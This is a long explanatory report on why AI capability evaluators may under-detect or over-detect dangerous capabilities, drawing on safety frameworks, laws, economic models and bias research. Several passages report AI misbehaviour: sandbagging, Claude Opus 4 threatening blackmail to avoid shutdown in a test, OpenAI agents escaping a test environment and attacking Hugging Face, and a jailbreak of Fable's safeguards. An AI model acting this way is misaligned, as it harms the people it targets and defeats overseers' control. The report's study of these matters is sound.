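# Evaluator bias when a dangerous capability finding is costly

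## What follows when a test finds a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or automating a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and government bodies and specialist organisations run some too. The evaluator is the person, team or organisation that runs, scores or interprets the test, whether inside or outside the developer. A positive finding is the evaluator's conclusion that a model has or may have a dangerous capability.

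When a test finds a dangerous capability, the company's own policy or a law may require it to build safeguards, delay the release, restrict who can use the model or report to a government. The people who would bear those costs often run the test or pay for it, so they may gain if it finds nothing. This stake could lead to under-detection, which means failing to find a capability that is present, whether by accident, unconscious bias or design.

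The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which are public policies on what a developer will do when a model reaches a given level of capability.

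### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow one evaluation, such as the one for biological weapons, from start to finish. OpenAI's staff begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves it. The threat model is the basis for a capability threshold, the level of capability at which the framework requires some action. A model reaches the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for biology if it gives "novices" (people with only basic technical training) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021.

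No one can test that directly without asking novices to build weapons, so evaluators use stand-ins. Domain experts write tasks that cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The capability threshold concerns what people could do with the model in the world, so someone has to judge how well a test score reflects that.

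Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's evaluators are supposed to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. They use the most powerful system settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, evaluators should also try further training, because outsiders could do the same. OpenAI regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge later.

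The scores go into a Capabilities Report for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. The group weighs the scores alongside other evidence, including how sound the methods were. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group then makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee has oversight.

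By default, every step takes place inside the company. Third-party evaluators take part if OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If the automated tests stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. That conclusion is a rule-out, a claim that the model is below the threshold, and it needs evidence that the capability is absent. A low score is evidence of this only if the elicitation was good.

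### If-then commitments

Most safety frameworks take an "if-then" form: if a model reaches a given capability, the developer must take specified steps, which are the triggered obligation. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

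In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.

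For a High cyber model, OpenAI must have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, and that version did not yet specify them. The requirements also vary by field. A High finding on AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, requires only the security controls.

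The wording leaves room for judgement about what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice or a "reasonably hardened" target. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

### What a positive finding costs

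OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) gives the clearest public account of the consequences for a developer. The company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, put all of the model's agentic uses under monitoring, and said it would bring in government agencies and AI safety organisations to test it.

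Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many Astra workloads remained paused.

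The finding caused only part of that disruption. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident, not involving Astra, in which its models had exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first shutdown of risky workloads followed that incident. The finding led OpenAI to place Astra workloads under its strictest security tier and monitor every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI did not say how much of the two-week pause was due to each.

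Safeguards can also displease customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, and that the company's new rule of keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate misuse "carries real costs for us with customers". A developer may also have to limit a release to a few approved organisations. DW reported, for example, that the US government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. The finding may become public too, since OpenAI undertakes to publish its evaluation results for major releases and must describe the safeguards for models past the High threshold.

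### What the law requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. By late 2026 California had a law in force, New York's was about to take effect, and the European Union had begun to enforce its rules for new models. Most of the duties apply regardless of what the tests find.

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same structure. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

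The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that AI companies can sign as a way to meet binding obligations under the EU AI Act. The Act's rules for these models became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

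| | Owed whatever the tests find | Owed because of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (large developers) | Publish a safety framework and review it yearly. With each new frontier model, publish a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. | Do whatever the developer's own framework prescribes. |
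| New York RAISE Act (large developers, from 1 January 2027) | The same kinds of documents, plus a disclosure statement that the developer renews every two years. | Do whatever the developer's own framework prescribes. |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Assess the four risks and any others identified. Submit a model report before the model goes on the market. | If the risk is not acceptable, add mitigations and reassess until it is. |

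The two state laws also require reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include a death caused by a model that escaped control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. A high score on a weapons test is not such an incident, and the public learns of it through the summary released with the model.

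In California and New York, a finding creates a legal duty mainly through the developer's own promises. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company in the large-developer class, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The company can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did with its policy in 2026, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. Some of OpenAI's if-then commitments may therefore fall outside the state laws.

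The EU Code goes further on outside testing. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to an encyclopedia entry on the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories are exempt if they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, as the law firm Spencer Fane noted. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

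### The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic

The government has already taken models off the market without such a statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

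It is unclear whether a capability finding contributed to the decision. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics, and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that a US company had warned officials of a bypass that opened up the models' cyber capabilities. By these accounts, the trigger was a weakness in the safeguards, which mattered only because of the capabilities they were meant to restrict. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He did not say what the evaluation had found.

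Some press coverage names a capability test as a cause of the controls. *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* says that Mythos got into classified National Security Agency systems in an authorised exercise on 11 June, and that the exercise "is now being cited as a key trigger". Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Defense One (2026). An official gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official said the model found weaknesses within hours, but did not say that it had exploited them that fast. The press thus reports that a capability finding helped cause the restriction, but these accounts contain no official confirmation. Developers can draw a lesson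 from the restriction whether or not the finding helped cause it. Kessler told the same hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Four causes of a false negative

A false negative is a test result that misses a capability the model has. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a capability that is present, so a test with a sensitivity of 80% misses one dangerous model in five. Misses have different causes, which a hypothetical case helps to separate. Suppose a model can help a novice build a weapon, and it is given a test of 100 tasks with an indicative threshold of 60. With the best possible tools and prompts it would solve 65, but the evaluator reports 50.

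One explanation is that nobody had yet worked out the combination of tools and prompts that gets the model to 65, in which case an evaluator with no stake in the result would also have reported 50.

An evaluator can also be biased without realizing it, and believe the report they write. For example, an evaluator tries two set-ups and gets a score of 50. The score looks plausible and allows the release to go ahead, and the evaluator stops there. If the first run had produced 65, the same person might have spent a week looking for a bug in the scoring.

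Deliberate withholding is a separate case, where the evaluator gets a score of 65 and omits that run, or knows which tool would raise the score and chooses not to use it.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, but this is separate from any bias caused by the evaluator's stake in the result.

The published report shows the same 50 in every case, and the law does not separate the cases cleanly. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". An evaluator who hides a result cannot claim good faith, while one who had reached the limits of the available methods has a strong claim to the exemption. The biased evaluator acted in good faith, so a court would have to decide whether stopping at 50 was reasonable.

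## Why an evaluator may gain from finding nothing

The evaluator who stops at 50 in that example may be choosing the option that burdens them least, without lying. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when this is true.

### A model of search effort

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability with probability p. The evaluator chooses an amount of effort e, measured here in days of elicitation. If the capability is present, the probability of finding it is

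d(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

where λ (lambda) stands for how quickly effort pays off. This probability is the test's sensitivity, and each extra day adds less to it than the day before. If λ is 0.1 per day, about 7 days of work give a sensitivity of 50%, 23 days give 90% and 46 days give 99%.

A positive finding costs the evaluator C, which covers safeguards, delay and lost sales. A missed danger causes an expected harm L, and the evaluator bears a share s of it through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, so a miss costs the evaluator sL. Assume that a positive finding prevents the harm and that the test never gives a false positive. Leaving aside the cost of the work itself, the evaluator's expected cost is

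p × [d(e) × C + (1 − d(e)) × sL] = p × sL + p × d(e) × (C − sL)

Effort appears only in the last term. If C is greater than sL, every extra day of searching raises the expected cost, so the evaluator does best by searching as little as the rules allow. If sL is greater than C, an extra day lowers the expected cost by p × λ × exp(−λe) × (sL − C), and the evaluator should continue until this saving falls to the price of a day's staff and computing.

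Suppose a missed capability has a 5% chance of leading to $200 billion of damage, so that L is $10 billion. Let C be $200 million, s be 1% and p be 0.3. A miss then costs the developer $100 million. The developer's expected cost is $45 million at 50% sensitivity and $57 million at 90%. The sixteen more days of searching needed to reach 90% would therefore cost it an expected $12 million, not counting wages, but would cut the expected harm to everyone from $1.5 billion to $300 million. Before wages, the developer would benefit from the extra searching only if s were above C/L, which is 2% here. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would raise s by 0.01 percentage points.

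*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result in a richer model. A firm can pay to gather evidence before it decides whether to launch a product that may be dangerous. The law caps the firm's liability below the full harm, and a regulator can penalise the firm only if harm occurs. Even if the regulator sets the penalty at the cap, the firm launches on weaker evidence of safety than would be best for society, provided that the ratio of harm to benefit is higher for society than for the firm. Firms that start out more worried about their product gather more evidence, though still too little. With no penalty, a firm gathers no evidence and launches at once. It would do the same if the profit from a launch exceeded the capped penalty (the case in which C exceeds sL), because launching would then be profitable even if the product were certain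 to do harm.

The least searching an evaluator can do under the rules depends on what they specify. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point to American rules that require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test against a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. AI rules are vaguer. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the EU Code of Practice requires "state-of-the-art model evaluations". That wording leaves room to argue about how much elicitation is enough.

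*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers already scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. It attributes this to incentives, not to a lack of competence among staff.

### What a negative result is worth

A negative result from a weak search still lowers the probability that the capability is present, but not by much. With no false positives, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a negative:

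p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 per day, it works out as follows.

| Days of effort | Sensitivity | Chance that the capability is present after a negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | 50% | 18% |
| 16 | 80% | 8% |
| 23 | 90% | 4% |
| 46 | 99% | 0.4% |

The starting probability matters too. If p were only 5%, a negative result at 50% sensitivity would leave a 2.6% chance that the model has the capability. Such a test may therefore be good enough for a weak model but become inadequate as newer models become more likely to have the capability.

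Readers of the evaluator's report usually see the negative result but not the sensitivity of the evaluation. A developer gains if the public assumes 90% sensitivity when the truth is 50%, because it gets the benefit of a rule-out and saves 16 days. If customers and regulators could judge the effort, they would trust a negative result more when the search was thorough, and the developer would have a commercial reason to keep searching.

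### Not searching and not reporting

A rule that stops evaluators from withholding a finding may make them less willing to search for one.

Polinsky and Shavell model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and suppress bad news. Customers grow only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish whatever it learns. Knowledge is then worth less to firms, so fewer of them test. Either rule can be better for society, because the extra testing under voluntary disclosure brings more good news to light, and this may outweigh the bad news that firms suppress. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should require disclosure.

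SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk discourages developers from withholding dangerous findings. For the same reason, the ban may make a developer less willing to look for them, unless another rule specifies how hard it must look.

The two behaviours can also combine. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) models someone who must test at certain times but can also run unrequested tests and conceal unfavourable results. Whether they do so depends on what testing costs them. An AI developer could likewise run trial evaluations before the one it reports.

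### When a warning helps a rival

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) describes why a laboratory might withhold a warning about a dangerous capability: the warning would also reveal its progress to competitors. This reason is unrelated to safeguards or regulators.

In Ding's model, Laboratory A has finished an evaluation and privately knows whether it produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether it has passed a technical milestone, which makes it "advanced", and what reporting would cost, for instance to validate the finding and redact sensitive details. A can warn the public only if it has the evidence, and even then it may stay silent. Outside defenders respond to a warning by patching software or taking other precautions, which makes an accident less likely. An accident would hurt both A and its rival, Laboratory B. B sees only whether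 A issues a warning, and then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research.

Ding assumes that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning is some evidence that A is ahead. B has more to gain from accelerating if A is advanced, as long as B can still catch up. A also loses more from B's pursuit if it has a lead to protect.

A reports if its reporting cost is below b − Kx, where b is its benefit from reporting, x is the probability that B accelerates after a warning, and K is A's loss if B does. K is larger for an advanced laboratory, so its cut-off is lower and it stays silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, b is 4, x is about 0.61, and K is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, which gives cut-offs of 2.18 and 3.39. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 would therefore warn the public only if it were not advanced, even with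 the same evidence. If reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12, 18% of advanced laboratories that hold such evidence report it, compared with 28% of the others.

B accounts for this selection, so it infers less progress from a warning than from a finding that A had to publish. It accelerates after only some warnings. If B always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would withhold warnings that the remaining ones would no longer justify accelerating.

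In this model, subsidizing reporting produces more warnings but also makes B more likely to accelerate after each one. If the subsidy raises b from 4 to 7, reporting rises to 33% among advanced laboratories and 50% among the others, and B accelerates after every warning. The warnings lower the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points when b is 4 but raise it by 0.077 percentage points when b is 7. The safest value is about 2.5, which takes only a modest subsidy. If A stood to lose enough from an accident, the safest subsidy would be zero.

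Ding gets better results by adding a confidential channel that lets A inform defenders without B's knowledge. In the example, the channel is available alongside public warnings but reaches fewer defenders, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use it. The probability that B accelerates after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%. If it were any higher, every advanced laboratory that reported would do so confidentially, and public warnings would come only from laboratories that B has no reason to pursue. Reporting rises to 31% among advanced laboratories and 33% among the others, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

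Ding chose these parameters to show the mechanism, so the percentages are no guide to how real laboratories behave. The model also assumes that A already has the evidence and decides only whether to disclose it, not how hard to look for it. Because A loses nothing by staying silent, having the evidence cannot leave it worse off, and it has no reason to avoid testing. It would have a reason if the law required it to publish, or if an opponent in court could obtain its files.

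### The legal risk of writing a danger down

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes how American liability law can reward a manufacturer for not knowing whether its products are harmful. People who fall ill years after exposure to a product need research linking their illness to it before they can sue. The manufacturer is in the best position to do that research, and it can expect that nobody else will. It can generally avoid liability by doing none, whereas finding a hazard may give plaintiffs the evidence they need. The paper concludes that it is "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance", and reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of chemicals in commerce. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) argues that many corporations have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by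 controlling the research on their own products.

This reasoning is strongest for harms that appear slowly and could have many causes. Wagner acknowledged that it may fail where harm is immediate, or where a rare illness points to one substance, since causation is then much easier to prove. Harms from dangerous AI capabilities probably also vary in how easy they are to trace. Hugging Face told OpenAI within days that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. If a chatbot helped a novice with a pathogen, the link might be much harder to trace, and the developer's own test results could be the best evidence that the model was able to help.

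Ordinary memos carry a similar risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a legal guide warning companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible flaw may later implicate the company. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision against the carmaker, as a precedent for companies losing in court after discussing risks internally. They propose making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so that thin records count against the developer.

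Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, "leaves a considerable paper trail when done correctly", according to the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. AI companies have a disincentive to create that trail, they write, because opponents in a lawsuit could use it to show that the company knew of a flaw. They suggest using attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with lawyers out of an opponent's hands. Lawyers would direct some testing for the purpose of legal advice, and a different team would handle testing for business reasons.

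No court had ruled directly on the idea when they wrote. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California did so in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about alleged bias in hiring software. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that the judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because its attorneys had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. Favro's *AI Governance* explains that Workday also helped its case by restricting the data, code and results to people who needed them for that legal advice.

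Secrecy of this kind would hamper a safety team, which needs to circulate a finding so that people can act on it. Eichen and colleagues say it is safest to disclose little or nothing from the testing to regulators or the public, because even a summary may forfeit the privilege for the material behind it. Even with the privilege, opponents can question employees about what they learned, and courts do not protect routine business work just because a lawyer took part. A dangerous capability evaluation that feeds into a release decision may well count as routine business work. State law will also often require the developer to publish a summary of the evaluation.

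A plaintiff can use what a company knew against it, as California has in its case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous". It cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and says the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab".

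### Incentives to find a danger

The same complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. A developer that avoids learning about a danger may therefore also be sued. The case concerns containing models during testing, not a failed capability evaluation, but liability for a missed danger would work the same way, and it would raise s in the effort model.

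Outsiders can also raise s if they are likely to find what the developer missed. After the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, which were already on the market, a developer may prefer to discover a problem at a time it chooses. A company that has built its reputation on safety has even more to lose if someone else finds the problem first.

Staff have their own motives. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. An evaluator who believes this has a strong personal reason to catch a dangerous capability, even if the employer would bear only a small share of the harm.

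An evaluator can also gain from an alarming result. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings about a new model's capabilities do well in the media and on social media, which pressures evaluation organisations to look for them. Developers benefit too, because a warning that a model could help with cyberattacks implies that it is good at cybersecurity. They can promote such results through the access they give outside testers and the findings they feature in the reports they publish with a model. Leicht adds that some funders support both evaluation organisations and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluations.

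Anthropic has faced this accusation publicly. In April 2026 it announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The remark came from a competitor and does not show that Anthropic overstated what the model could do.

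The evidence of exaggeration is better in research on "scheming", where evaluators test whether a model will secretly act against its developers' or users' wishes. According to Transformer, a July 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute found that many of these studies lacked control conditions and that people often interpreted them in "exaggerated or unwarranted ways". In one well-known experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal his affair if he shut it down. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the aim was a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible", and described removing the model's harmless options one by one.

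Researchers in the field answered that extreme cases reveal real dangers, and that the criticism did not apply to every study. The institute acknowledged good work in its report, including a 2024 paper with a strong control condition. The criticism also only partly applies to dangerous capability evaluations. Removing every harmless option can mislead an evaluator who wants to know what a model tends to do, but pushing the model as far as possible is the correct way to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it.

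### When the bias runs towards over-detection

Two more terms account for these rewards in the effort model. R is the attention, funding or influence the evaluator gains from a positive finding, and F is its expected loss from raising a false alarm, mainly the damage to its reputation if someone disproves the finding.

If the capability is present, the evaluator gains from finding it when R + sL is greater than C. If the capability is absent, the evaluator gains from reporting it anyway when R is greater than C + F. In the earlier example, C was $200 million and sL was $100 million, so the developer would gain from detecting a real danger only if R, its benefit from a positive finding, exceeded $100 million. It would gain from announcing a false one only if R exceeded $200 million plus F. If R fell between those values, the developer would be better off with an accurate result whether or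 not the capability was present.

An evaluator's net bias is therefore towards over-detection when a positive finding costs it little or nothing and brings valuable attention. This may be true of an academic who tests a model that is already on sale, since someone else would pay for any safeguards. It may also be true of a developer that has already built the safeguards for an earlier model, because another positive finding adds little to its costs.

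F probably differs between evaluators as well. A company facing an expensive finding has the money and the motive to contest it. Apollo Research, a British non-profit that develops scheming evaluations, wrote in January 2024 that trustworthy evaluations matter most when a decision not to deploy would be costly enough for a company to fight in court. It judged that evaluations were "not yet resistant to this level of scrutiny", in a passage quoted by Transformer. An evaluator who expects a well-funded challenge has a reason to hold back a doubtful positive, since a doubtful negative on an unreleased model is much less likely to meet one.

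C is largest for a developer about to release a model without the required safeguards. That developer can often get the publicity by promoting the model's high scores on general coding or science benchmarks, which don't trigger any obligation. It can then still prefer a low result on the test tied to a capability threshold.

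## How a stake in the result shifts judgement without intent

The effort model assumes that evaluators consider the downsides and then choose how hard to look. Many evaluators want the right answer, and would say that their employer's interests don't affect their judgement. People like this can still drift towards the answer that suits them. Psychologists have studied this as motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion to be true changes how a person gathers and weighs the evidence.

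Psychologists often describe this shift as a switch between two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim, and they can find some support for almost anything. If the claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" and can usually find a reason to say no. The evaluator who accepted a score of 50, but would have looked for a bug if it had been 65, switched questions without noticing.

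Kunda (1990) argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. If Kunda is right, the bias should be small when the evidence is plain, such as when a model breaks into a well-defended test network. It should be larger when the result is open to interpretation, such as when a model scores 58 on a biology test with an indicative threshold of 60.

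### When people stop checking

*Motivated Skepticism* (1992), by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, describes a sham medical test. According to Decision Science News, a blog on decision research, participants were told that it tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched for a change of colour. Some believed that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, so everyone saw the same thing. Those who believed a change meant they were healthy, and so got bad news, waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again.

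In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information, and could stop once they had made up their minds. Participants who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good. Those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to a newspaper column quoted in Decision Science News.

Checking bad news more carefully can be rational. Someone who feels well has good reason to doubt a test strip that indicates a serious illness, just as an evaluator does when a model that did poorly last month gets a surprisingly high score. The sham test cannot fully separate this reasonable doubt from wishful thinking.

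Even reasonable checks bias the result if the evaluator applies them only to high scores. Suppose that software faults push a tenth of true positives below the threshold. The evaluator doesn't investigate those low scores, so a test that would otherwise have a sensitivity of 90% has a sensitivity of 81%.

Participants in the sham test faced a choice like the one an AI evaluator faces when deciding whether to try another set-up, rerun a test or stop. But the participants were alone and afraid for their own health. An evaluator usually has colleagues, may have a written plan that fixes the number of runs, and is protecting an employer's schedule.

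### One lawsuit read from two sides

Experiments that assign people to sides at random give cleaner evidence, because a random role carries no information about the truth. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a case in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. Participants worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew they had the same material. Each then wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award. They then had 30 minutes to negotiate.

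The experimenters told half the participants their roles before they read the file and the other half only after they had made their two estimates. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the design was based on the idea that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

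The two sides' predictions can be far apart. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case with business students who knew their roles from the start. Among the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs' predictions of the judge's award averaged $21,783 higher than defendants', and the actual award was $30,560.

Participants in these disputes played the parties, whereas Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested people who argued for someone else. He had 391 law students hold mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case and then asked them who would win. Over half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The share among students who played judges was in between. Most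 students had received their role no more than 40 minutes earlier.

The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation is the meeting where a group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs mixed evidence about a model. Its members know whom they work for before they see any scores, just as the more biased pairs knew their side before they read the testimony. Unlike litigants, they are supposed to be neutral, which may limit their bias. But a litigant faces an opponent with the opposite bias, while an evaluation may have nobody whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous.

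Giving evaluators more information won't necessarily reduce their bias. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators who received more background information became more biased, and that people remembered more of what favoured their own side.

### What paid advisers privately believe

A biased public statement might just be tact or salesmanship, so Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman compared what advisers said in public with what they reported in private when they were paid for accuracy (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010).

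The main experiment put 112 participants in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. The advisers first gave public reports on the company's value. Each adviser then made a private valuation, which only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

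Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They knew their role had affected them but badly misjudged how much. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' average.

The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to award them future business. These differences had no statistically significant effect on the private valuations, but with only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even advisers on the flat fee favoured their client's side, which shows that a flat fee is not enough to make people neutral.

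A follow-up with another 112 people kept the flat fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Advisers who never met their client erred in the client's favour by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Advisers could also bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Of all the advisers, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

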